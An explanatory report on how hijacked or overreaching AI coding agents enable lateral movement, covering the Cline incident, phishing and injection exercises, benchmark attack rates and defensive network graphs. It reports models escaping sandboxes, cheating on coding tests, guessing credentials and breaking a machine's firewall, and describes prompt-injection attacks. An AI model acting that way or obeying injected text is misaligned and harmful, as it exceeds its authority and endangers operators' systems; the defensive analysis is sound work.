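# Lateral Movement Risks from AI Agents with Shell and Network Access

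## What lateral movement is and what an AI agent adds to it

Lateral movement is the part of a computer intrusion in which an attacker who already controls one machine or account uses it to get into others. The problem is decades older than language models. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes typed commands. Programmers now routinely run agents on their work computers, where the agents can use saved passwords and open network connections. If someone hijacks such an agent, or it oversteps its task, its commands may reach machines its owner never meant it to access.

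### Machines, accounts and networks

A host is any computer or other device on a network, such as a laptop, a server or a rented machine in a data centre. A process is a program running on a host, and it can start other processes. A shell is a program that takes typed commands and runs them with the rights of the account that started it. An account is an identity to which a machine or service grants permissions. A credential is anything that proves that identity, such as a password, a cryptographic key or an access token (a string of characters that software uses in place of a password). A stolen credential usually works as well for the thief as for its owner, because the machine receiving it checks the credential and cannot tell who is presenting it.

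One host can offer many services at a single network address. A port is a number between 0 and 65,535 that the host uses to determine which process should receive an incoming connection. A firewall controls which connections get through. According to *Network security fundamentals*, 2025 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), firewalls tend to work down a list of "allow" and "deny" rules until one matches, and a good list ends with a rule that refuses everything else. The guidance recommends allowlists, which permit only what is on them, over deny lists, which miss anything nobody thought to include. It also recommends segmentation, or splitting a network into smaller ones and controlling the traffic between them, and least privilege, or giving people and systems only the access their work needs.

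A single physical computer can hold several environments that behave like separate hosts. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system on hardware that software imitates. A container is lighter and shares the host's operating system with any other containers there. NIST (2017), the American standards institute, describes containers as operating-system virtualization combined with the packaging of application software. Red Hat's *Demystifying application containers and virtual machines* (2020) explains that a program in a container runs much like any other program on the host, but the host tags its files, processes and network connections, and only components with the same tag can interact.

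A cluster is a group of hosts that administrators run as one. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, a cluster consists of worker machines called nodes and a control plane that manages them (Kubernetes, *Cluster Architecture*). An intruder who has a credential with broad rights over the control plane can start programs on many hosts, so that credential is much more useful to them than a login for one node.

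### Lateral movement and its neighbours

An invented firm of architects has four hosts: Dana's laptop, a file server, a payroll server, and the laptop of Omar, who administers the network. There is no AI in the office yet. An outsider gains initial access by emailing Dana an attachment that starts a hostile program under her account when she opens it. The program connects to a computer the outsider runs and waits for commands, which is called command and control. The outsider then logs in to the file server with a password stored on Dana's laptop. This is lateral movement, because the outsider now controls a second host. A mistake in the file server's configuration lets Dana's ordinary account take on an administrator's rights. This is privilege escalation, because the outsider has gained more power on the same host. With those rights, the outsider reads a key that Omar left on the file server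 and uses it to log in to the payroll server, which is lateral movement again. Finally, the outsider copies the salary records to a machine outside the firm, which is data theft, or exfiltration.

Real intrusions are rarely this orderly. CERT NZ's *Lifecycle of a ransomware attack* treats lateral movement and privilege escalation as happening in tandem, with each new credential opening another device, which may hold another credential. Attackers can also skip some stages. If Dana had kept the salary records on her own laptop, the outsider could have stolen them without any lateral movement. Similarly, an agent tricked by hostile text into emailing out a confidential file has leaked data without moving to another machine or account.

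Security professionals take their names for these stages from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains and bases on real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). A "tactic" in the catalogue is the attacker's reason for an action, and the "techniques" under it are ways of carrying it out. ATT&CK defines lateral movement as the techniques that adversaries "use to enter and control remote systems on a network". MITRE notes that intruders may bring their own remote-access tools or use legitimate credentials with tools the network already has, and that the second approach can be harder to spot. Both lateral steps in the architects' office used the second approach. By October 2026, the part of the catalogue that covers company networks had grown to 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

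AI has exposed small gaps in this vocabulary. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 observations fitted a category in the version of ATT&CK then current, but that version had no entry for an AI system deciding in real time where to go next, or moving from one stage of an attack to another without a person. The October 2026 edition has since added AI-enabled techniques. Only 54 of the 832 accounts had used a model for lateral movement. That figure covers people using AI as their own tool, not a firm's own agent acting against it. The sample is also a poor guide to attackers in general, because it includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in some detail.

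*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) tests a defensive system on a dataset from Los Alamos National Laboratory that covers 12,425 users and 17,684 machines over 58 days, with roughly 1.65 billion recorded events. To decide which machine to cut off in a network that size, a defender has to work out which accounts can log in where, and so which routes the intruder still has. The attacker in the paper's threat model mostly abuses valid accounts and needs no exotic software flaws, in line with the staged attacks in the Los Alamos data.

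### How an agent works

An agent has two main parts. The model is a language model, which takes in and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which passes it instructions, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the local machine and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a shell command. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request. The loop is simple enough that the research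 prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) implements it in 18 lines of code.

The model never accesses files or network connections directly. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, divide each step into three layers: the model chooses an action, the harness checks it against policy and passes it on, and the operating system or an outside service carries it out. In the slides' example, one request to fix a bug in a search function starts six processes, including text searches, tests and code checkers. If the harness starts such processes under the user's account, they get the user's permissions, and a log that records only the account will not show whether the user or the agent acted.

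Harnesses differ far more than the loop does. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found one that gives the model only a shell and has no safety measures except limits on cost and on the number of steps. By contrast, Codex combines policy rules, a second language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox (an environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside it can access). *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how a user can set permissions for each tool, allowing every use, approving each use separately or forbidding the tool. Even a strict setting may not cover every tool. By Bolin's account, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

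It therefore makes little sense to call a model safe or dangerous for a network without saying what it is connected to. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies say that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk it can introduce. Attackers can also move laterally from agent to agent, as well as from laptop to server. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component that an organisation had connected, without much review, to an agent that sorts customer-support tickets. Because the network is poorly segmented, the attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

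### Scripts, people and agents

Suppose Dana now runs a coding agent on her laptop, under her account. If an outsider hijacks the agent, two stages of the attack described earlier become shorter. Nobody has to trick Dana into opening an attachment, because the agent is already inside the network with her consent. The outsider may not need a command-and-control connection either, because the model can choose the next step by itself.

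Offices have long run automated jobs under privileged accounts. A backup script on Dana's laptop might hold the same password as the agent, but it follows the steps its programmer wrote. If the file server returns an unexpected error, the script stops or uses whatever fallback the programmer provided. An attacker who wants it to do something else has to rewrite it. A human intruder can read the error, guess what it means and try another way in, but works slowly, gets bored and can attend to only a few machines at once.

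An agent has some of the strengths of both a script and a human administrator. It can read output that nobody prepared it for and change its plan accordingly, at machine speed. It can also run in parallel. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that agents may create subagents to handle parts of a complex task, with limited human oversight while they work. An agent also acts on text it reads in a way that neither a backup script nor a sensible administrator does. Web pages, emails and error messages enter the same prompt as the user's instructions, and prompt injection is text of this kind that the agent wrongly treats as instructions.

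The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) describes the difference agents make in terms of access and autonomy. Access determines the blast radius, which is everything someone could read, change or reach by taking over the agent, and autonomy determines how much the agent can do there without a person. The article draws on research by Token Security, a company with a commercial interest in the problem, and its language about relentless agents warrants some caution. It concedes that a capable human team with unlimited time could, in theory, exploit many of the same weaknesses. On this view, an agent can persist with little effort, trying more routes and giving up on fewer of them.

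Vallabhaneni and colleagues argue that no current model can take in a whole corporate network at once, because the map of who logs in where far exceeds the amount of text it can process. They raise this as a problem for defenders who want to use language models as analysts. It is probably less of a problem for an intruder, who needs only one working path and can discover it one host at a time.

### The argument in four premises

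The case for treating agents as a lateral-movement risk is a chain:

1. Agents can be turned, by hostile text or by overreach in pursuit of their own task.
2. A turned agent holds usable routes and credentials.
3. It can find a path to other machines or accounts, and use it.
4. Existing controls often fail to stop it.

All four steps have to happen for the same agent on the same occasion. The chance of a complete chain is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where each p is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. As an illustration, if each step had a 50% chance, the complete chain would have a one in sixteen chance, and an attacker who tried a thousand agents at one company could expect about sixty successes. A defender can stop the attack by preventing any one step. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, since an organisation careless enough to give an agent its administrator's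 password may well be careless about monitoring too.

Experiments can partly settle whether agents can be turned against their operators. The premise would be supported by tests showing that current models in realistic harnesses follow planted instructions, and by incidents where an agent crossed a boundary with no attacker involved. A single laboratory failure by an old model would be weak evidence. The premise would weaken if success rates stayed close to zero even when attackers adapted to the defence and tried repeatedly, or if designers found a reliable way to keep outside text from triggering any consequential action.

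The credentials and network access available to an agent turned against its operator depend on how it is deployed, so measuring the model can't establish them. The useful evidence is surveys of agents at work that record which credentials they can read, how long those credentials last, and which internal hosts they can connect to. Long-lived keys and open internal networks would support the premise that a turned agent has the access it needs to move laterally. If most agents run in isolated environments with narrow credentials that expire within minutes, a turned agent would usually be unable to reach other machines. The premise could easily hold for agents on programmers' laptops but not for those in well-built cloud services.

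The best evidence that an agent can find and use a path through a network would be logs from real intrusions that show the agent itself choosing the next host. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is an obvious place to look for them. Tests also help if the network resembles a real one and the testers have not given the agent the route. It would count against the claim if agents got stuck on the first machine, needed a person to pick every target, or succeeded only on practice networks full of planted weaknesses.

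The premise about controls is the hardest to judge fairly, because of the word "often". An incident is evidence that a sandbox or firewall is weak only if the control was enabled and properly configured when the agent got past it. If nobody had installed the control, the incident shows only poor adoption, which calls for a different remedy. Blocked attempts would be evidence that controls work, but organisations have little reason to publish them, so the public record overrepresents failures. Controlled trials that run the same attack with and without a given defence would be better evidence than a longer list of incidents.

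## When an AI agent counts as compromised

An AI agent is compromised when it uses its access for purposes its operator did not authorise. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and decides what it can reach, and the user is whoever gives it a task. When Dana runs a coding agent on her office laptop, she is the user and her architecture firm is the operator. If she ran it on her own computer at home, she would be both.

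Security teams usually call a machine compromised once an outsider controls it, but that test would miss an agent that misuses its access with no outsider involved. An agent that reads a hostile web page and ignores it has been attacked but not compromised, and an agent with an unpatched flaw is vulnerable but not compromised until someone exploits the flaw. Permission is also different from authorisation. The file server may let Dana's agent read every drawing in the office because her account can, but the firm never authorised the agent to send them to a competitor.

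### Four routes to compromise

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the security risks of agents into careless or malicious users, models that take harmful actions nobody asked for, and external attackers. The last group combines two problems with different remedies. An attacker can exploit an ordinary bug in the software around the model, which programmers can fix, or write text that misleads the model, for which nobody has a complete fix. Separating them gives four routes:

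- Hostile content: the agent follows instructions that an outsider hid in a web page, file or message.
- A deceived or malicious user: the person giving the agent its task passes on an attacker's instructions, or has harmful aims of their own.
- A software flaw: an attacker exploits a bug in the harness, or tampers with a component that the harness loads (a supply-chain attack).
- Overreach: the model breaks a limit on its own initiative, often to finish its task.

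*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that takes orders through messaging apps and can administer the computer it runs on. Some of the attackers the paper considers plant hostile content or tamper with plugins. Others are legitimate users of a shared system who try to break out of their own part of it. The paper also describes agents that drift away from the task with no attacker involved.

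An agent that an attacker owns from the start is a different problem from a compromised one. If an outsider connects a model to hacking tools and points it at the architects' office, the agent is doing what its operator, the outsider, wants. The firm cannot cut that agent's permissions or fix its harness, so it has to defend its own machines. Cases of this kind, such as the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, can help establish whether models can move through a network, but they are not evidence that anyone can turn a firm's own agent against it.

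### The confused deputy

Hostile content exploits what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone leads a trusted program to misuse its own authority. The problem is older than language models. Suppose Omar's backup program can read every file in the office. Dana cannot open the salary records, so she asks the program to back them up into her own folder. She gets the copy without stealing a password or breaking into anything, because the program checks its own permission to read the records, not hers.

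The usual remedy is to make the program act with the rights of whoever made the request, so the program must know who that was. A backup program can identify Dana because her request comes from her account, and it doesn't treat the contents of the files it copies as new requests. An agent lacks this separation because outside text enters the same prompt as the user's request. The harness can label the outside text, and developers can train the model to treat labeled text only as information. The model will then tend to do so, but this isn't guaranteed. Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, calls this shared channel the structural root of the problem, because an agent "cannot distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data at an architectural level".

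Stripping every instruction out of outside text would make many agents useless. A programmer who asks an agent to set up a new project wants it to follow the project's setup directions, which a stranger wrote. The agent has to judge which of those directions serve the user, so an attacker only has to write one that appears to serve the user.

An injection can also outlast the session in which the agent reads it. Deng and colleagues planted a false rule in OpenClaw's long-term memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. Anthropic warns that if a main agent trusts a subagent's report more than a raw web page, an injection that compromises the subagent can reach the main agent in a more believable form.

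### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its developers added a separate agent, built on Claude, to sort bug reports posted on the project's public page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, anyone could trigger this agent by posting a report, and the agent could run shell commands. A hostile report could therefore lead it to run an outsider's code. The agent had few permissions of its own, but the developers had not fully separated it from the automated job that published new versions of Cline, and that job held the publishing credentials.

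The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline privately on 1 January 2026. *Clinejection*, which he wrote as adnanthekhan, describes three more attempts to reach the company over the next five weeks. He went public on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. Cline also began replacing its publishing credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry from which programmers install software, and left the exposed one working. The next day, someone anonymously told Khan that they held valid credentials. Khan passed the warning on, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all.

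On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this affected everyone who installed that version during a window of about eight hours. The only change was that the package also installed OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, and Cline found no malicious code or stolen data. The harm was small because of what the intruder chose to publish, but the same token would have allowed something much worse.

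It is less certain that the attacker got in by hijacking an agent. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the agent followed the planted instructions every time. He also found signs that someone had tampered with the real release process between 31 January and 3 February, but wrote that it was unclear whether they had entered through the agent. Schneider thinks this is very likely, but concedes that the public advisory does not establish it. The attack also depended on a human mistake, because Cline had deleted the wrong token and the one the attacker needed still worked on 17 February.

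Schneider, a consultant who sells security assessments of agents, argues that persuading an agent is a new kind of lateral movement. An intruder who steals Dana's password has to log in with it somewhere, whereas one who persuades her agent never needs to handle the password. The agent's connections also look normal, which makes the intrusion hard to detect by watching the network. In practice, though, an attack can involve both methods. If Khan's explanation of the Cline case is right, the intruder used the agent to steal a token, and the rest of the attack was an ordinary use of stolen credentials.

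### Deceived and malicious users

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee gave the prompt to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reports that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 reruns of the prompt.

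The 96% figure comes from 25 runs of one prompt that had already worked, so it does not estimate how often such attacks succeed in general. The exercise also did not measure how often employees fall for the email. It did show that the model almost always complied once the employee had delivered this prompt. Anthropic says its model-level defences judge actions against the user's wishes, so they had nothing suspicious to detect when the user supplied the instruction. The company adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, but a careful contractor might have asked why setting up a project involved sending credentials to a stranger.

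After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The exercise had used the prompt to trick a user, but now any of those agents might pick it up as hostile content. The team added a marker string to the thread so that it would notice if one did.

An AI agent that resists hidden instructions (prompt injection) may still obey a malicious user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the testing report released with the model, shows that Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the report. But when tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

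### Flaws in the surrounding software

An attacker can sometimes compromise an agent without manipulating the model. When programmers open a project in Claude Code, it prompts them to confirm that they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before this prompt appeared. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's configuration while starting up, so a programmer who opened a stranger's project to review it could end up running the stranger's code. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer before processing anything from the folder. Model training could not have fixed these flaws, because they were in the harness.

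Components that users add to an agent can also introduce flaws. Deng and colleagues cite an audit that found vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed agent tools. These tools are not necessarily malicious, but attackers can exploit them. For Cline's users, the Cline incident also falls into this category. If the sorting agent was the entry point, hostile content hijacked the company's agent, and users then suffered a supply-chain attack through a package they had good reason to trust.

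### Overreach without an attacker

Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes one way training can encourage such behaviour. Some practice environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, a method an intruder might also use to get into the next machine. Related cheating then appeared in environments where the model had not trained. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

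One of Anthropic's external testing partners saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox in isolated cases. The partner then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same weakness. Anthropic's own evaluations had not caught this, so its published rates of overreach may be too low.

An agent can also do damage through a series of small steps. In a case Deng and colleagues describe, a user asked OpenClaw for a basic security check. The agent then changed the firewall's rules and restarted services until the machine became inaccessible. Each action was defensible given the one before it, and no attacker was involved.

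### How often prompt injection succeeds

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents, and it tests new models against such attacks. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt between them.

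If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 100 this gives 9.5%, well above the measured figure. One possible reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in one scenario out of twenty and never works in the other nineteen. The average attempt still succeeds 0.1% of the time, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 4.3% of scenarios, because repeated attempts don't help in the other nineteen. Learning from failure should have the opposite effect, because it makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

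Rounding could also explain the whole gap. "Roughly 0.1%" could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives 4.9% to 13.9%, so the Opus 4.7 figures can't show whether the attempts were independent. The figures for an older model, Opus 4.5, are a better test. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on it succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth. Rounding can't explain that difference, so some scenarios must have been far more resistant than others.

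| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10; 4.8% after 15 | 3.9%; 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.7% after 10; 1.0% after 15 | 0.7%; 1.0% |

The figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from the Fable 5.1 system card and a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios, so they are not directly comparable with the Opus 4.7 result. Anthropic rounds Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate to 0.1%, but the exact rate is 0.07% (five successes in 7,124 runs). The measured results match the formula when it uses the exact rate, whereas the rounded rate would give 1.0% and 1.5%, which do not match.

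Other developers' models did worse on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the most robust of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Outside tests like this matter because not all developers publish comparable numbers. In early 2026 VentureBeat compared disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that only Anthropic had published how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts.

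Scores on a fixed set of attacks also go out of date. Soon after Opus 5's release, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The Fable 5.1 system card lists 4.8% for the same model. The later test included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains much of the rise, although the test set-up also changed in other ways.

The most worrying results come from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained to hijack coding agents. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, and at least once in every scenario. The rate against Fable 5.1 was 56.87%. When Anthropic switched on probes, which inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them, the rates fell to 18.21% for Opus 5 and 12.80% for Fable 5.1. With the probes on, the attacker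 still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1.

Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 happened when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. Anthropic's safety classifiers send requests that look related to hacking to Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the classifiers had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, so the attacks in the rest may have been easier to resist.

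Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and real attackers rarely know their target so well or get so many attempts. That is fair for an attack on one particular company, but much agent software is publicly available, so a patient attacker can practise on a private copy before approaching anyone. A success rate of 0.1% may also be enough for an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of agents. Model versions also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November.

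### Hard cases for the definition

Claude was compromised in the phishing exercise even though it obeyed its user, because Anthropic, the operator, had not authorised anyone to send its credentials to an outside address. The case is harder if the employee falls for the same email at home, as both user and operator. They chose to run the prompt and in a sense approved every word of it, but they did not agree to the theft hidden inside it, so this agent is compromised too. If the employee had known about the theft and wanted it, the agent at home would have been their tool, but the agent at work would still have been compromised, by an insider.

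The definition also covers an agent that breaks out of a sandbox to finish a task its operator wanted done, but only if "ends" includes intermediate ones. The agent set out to escape, and the operator had ruled that out by building the sandbox. The case is less clear when nobody wrote the restriction down. Suppose Dana's agent finds a key that Omar left on the file server and uses it to fetch a file Dana needs. No rule forbade this, but the right test seems to be whether Omar would have refused if the agent had asked, and he would have. This test also separates overreach from ordinary error. If Dana asks for a stricter firewall and the agent mistypes a rule, it has failed at an authorised task and is not compromised.

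In June 2026 Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated an attack that combines features of prompt injection and a supply-chain attack. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a software project with no obviously malicious code in it. Claude Code followed the project's setup directions, met an error and ran the suggested fix, which fetched a hidden command from outside and gave the attackers control under the developer's account. The attack resembles prompt injection because the agent acted on text that an outsider wrote, and a supply-chain attack because a human who followed the same directions would have run the same code. The agent counts as compromised either way, since neither the user nor the operator had authorised handing over the machine. Which category the attack is put in still matters for defence, because a filter that looks for hostile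 instructions would have had little to detect.

### Whether better training can solve the problem

The argument for relying on training is that models have improved quickly. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026), though this is only a comparison with earlier models. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if some attacks still succeed, training is enough in practice if it makes hijacking an agent harder than the other ways into a company, such as phishing a person.

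Anthropic's engineers do not think training is enough, and write that model-level protection will never be fully effective and "can't stand alone". OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A January 2026 review of 78 studies, cited by eWeek, found that attackers who tailor their text to a particular defence can get past many published defences. The results for Opus 5 are consistent with this. Single attacks from Gray Swan's fixed benchmark succeeded 0.4% of the time, while the attacker trained for its coding test succeeded on nine attempts out of ten. The tests differ in other respects, but the gap is large enough to suggest that low attack success rates partly reflect how little the attacker has adapted.

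Even if a model never followed hidden instructions, the other routes to compromise would remain open. The flaws in Claude Code's start-up were outside the model, and the phished employee's prompt came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. On overreach, Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. Its auto mode uses a second model to check actions before they run and stops about 83% of the overeager ones.

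The evidence that agents can be compromised is strong, although an attack's chance of success ranges from about one in a thousand for a generic attack on a good model to more than one in two for an attack tailored to its target. Limits outside the model are not sufficient by themselves. Anthropic's outbound filter once let an agent send files to an attacker through a domain on its approved list. Some agents also need dangerous access to do their jobs. A billing agent must be able to issue refunds, and a sandbox cannot distinguish a refund the company owes from one that a malicious email persuaded the agent to issue, so part of the defence still depends on the model's judgement.

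## How far a compromised agent can reach

Anyone who hijacks an agent can immediately use whatever the agent can use. How much further they get depends on which machines accept connections from the agent's machine and which credentials they find along the way. Security researchers often model this as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links (edges).

For a network of machines, an edge runs from machine u to machine v when:

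1. a network route from u to v is open,
2. v offers a service that accepts remote requests, such as remote login, and
3. a credential that works on v is available on u.

A defender can delete the edge by removing any one of these conditions, for example by blocking the route at a firewall or moving the credential elsewhere. Edges have a direction because access may run only one way. A backup server may be able to log in to every laptop in an office, even though no laptop can log in to it.

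On this graph, the agent's blast radius is the set of nodes an intruder could reach from the agent's machine by following any number of edges. Research on permissions uses a similar measure. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, graph-based methods define the scope of an attack's impact as every resource a given user or program can access.

### Where to cut

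A small software company has six systems. The agent runs on a programmer's laptop (L). The build server (B) turns source code into finished programs, and the package server (P) stores components that those programs use. The other three are a database (D), a cloud account (C) and a backup server (K). The six edges are L→B, L→P, P→B, B→D, B→C and C→K.

The laptop connects directly to only two systems, but an intruder who controls it can reach all five of the others. Even the backups are three steps away, through the build server and then the cloud account.

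| Edges removed | Systems still reachable from L | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | B, P, D, C, K | 5 |
| L→B | B, P, D, C, K | 5 |
| L→P | B, D, C, K | 4 |
| B→C | B, P, D | 3 |
| B→D and B→C | B, P | 2 |
| L→B and P→B | P | 1 |

Which connections are removed matters more than how many. Removing L→B shortens the list of the laptop's connections but protects nothing, because the intruder can still reach B through the package server. Removing P→B as well protects B, D, C and K, since every route to the last three passes through B. Removing L→P and P→B also removes two connections, but it protects only P, because the intruder can still reach B directly.

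The best cut depends on how valuable each system is and which connections people need, as well as on how many systems it protects. Removing both L→B and L→P would confine the intruder to the laptop, but the programmer probably needs those connections for work. Removing only B→C leaves three systems exposed, but it protects the backups, which the company would badly need after a ransomware attack.

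During an attack, a defender must similarly choose which machine to isolate. Isolating P would leave four systems exposed, while isolating B would leave only P exposed. The software that Vallabhaneni and colleagues built to help with such choices examines connections within two steps of suspicious activity. Starting from L, it would miss the backup server.

### Cutting edges in a real network

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) applied this approach to one large organisation, using data from eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had about 4.5 million edges and included 197,631 machines, along with accounts and security groups (sets of accounts that share permissions). An intruder could have started from each of 981 out of 1,000 randomly chosen machines and taken over more than 1,000 others.

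Heat-ray, their software, looks for small sets of edges whose removal would do most to break up the graph. An administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the software learns which kinds of change are practical. After one round, the number of dangerous starting points fell from 981 to 453. Dunagan and colleagues attribute this drop to just nine changes, which removed administrator rights from overly large groups, some with thousands of members. After ten rounds, 41 dangerous starting points remained.

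Simpler rules did much worse. One removed administrator rights from the groups that combined the most members with the most machines. Another limited each of the most dangerous-looking accounts to logging in to one machine. Together, they still left more than 240 dangerous starting points, because they treated each group or account separately, without accounting for its place in the wider network.

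The figures come from one organisation almost two decades ago, and the researchers calculated the improvement from the graph. They used their own guidelines to decide which changes were practical, so a real administrator might have accepted fewer. But the comparison between Heat-ray and the simpler rules is fair, since both worked on the same network.

*Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, a 2015 Microsoft post, gives the example of Bob, who administers a company's most important server from his workstation. Anyone else with administrator rights on that workstation can take it over and use Bob's access to reach the server. The workstation therefore needs as much protection as the server, but a list of important machines might leave it out. An agent running under Bob's account gives attackers another route to the server.

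A graph can also understate an intruder's reach, because intruders can create new edges. A software flaw can make a credential unnecessary, and a tunnel, which carries other traffic inside a permitted connection, can add a route. Intruders can also copy credentials between machines. Suppose B holds a key to K but has no route to it, while L has a route but no key. Neither B→K nor L→K is an edge under the definition above, but an intruder who controls both machines can copy the key from B to L and use it to reach K. A defender should therefore treat each newly exposed credential as usable from every machine the intruder already controls.

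### Where agents get their authority

Agents change the third condition for an edge, a usable credential, more than the others. An agent can get its authority from at least five places, often without anyone deciding to grant it.

**The user's own login.** Dana's agent has her account's permissions because it runs under her account, whether or not its task requires them. Permissions that a program gets from where it runs are called ambient authority, and they can extend to other machines. In Kerberos, a widely used login system that Dunagan and colleagues describe, Dana's computer stores a ticket after she logs in so that she does not have to keep typing her password. Anyone who controls the computer can use that ticket to act as Dana on other machines.

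Programmers often leave keys in configuration files and old project folders. An agent that can read these files can use the keys, even if the project ended years ago. Leaked tokens also featured in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

**Cloud identities.** A cloud provider can attach an identity to a rented machine so that programs on it can obtain temporary credentials as needed. This avoids leaving a permanent key on disk, but the authority is still ambient, so an agent on that machine may be able to use all of it.

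**Connectors.** Users can connect an agent to their email, code or file storage and give it permission to act on their behalf, which is called delegated authority. The agent usually receives an access token, which can be limited to certain actions, such as reading a calendar. Revoking that access may take more than disabling the user's password. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1550.001 Application Access Token* notes that on Amazon's cloud, a session an intruder creates with stolen credentials can stay active after those credentials stop working. It adds that even the service provider may struggle to spot such misuse, because it can look like ordinary work.

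**Shared service accounts.** A service account is an account for software rather than a person, and several programs may share one. The account needs enough access for all of them, so each program gets more than it needs. If an agent uses the account to read invoices and a payroll program uses it to pay salaries, an attacker who hijacks the agent may be able to change salaries.

Shared accounts were a large part of the problem in the Heat-ray study. Some automated scripts logged in to many machines with one powerful account, so an intruder on any of those machines could take over the rest. Dunagan and colleagues found a safer way to run such scripts, using a temporary account on each machine. Converting one existing script took fewer than 20 lines of new code.

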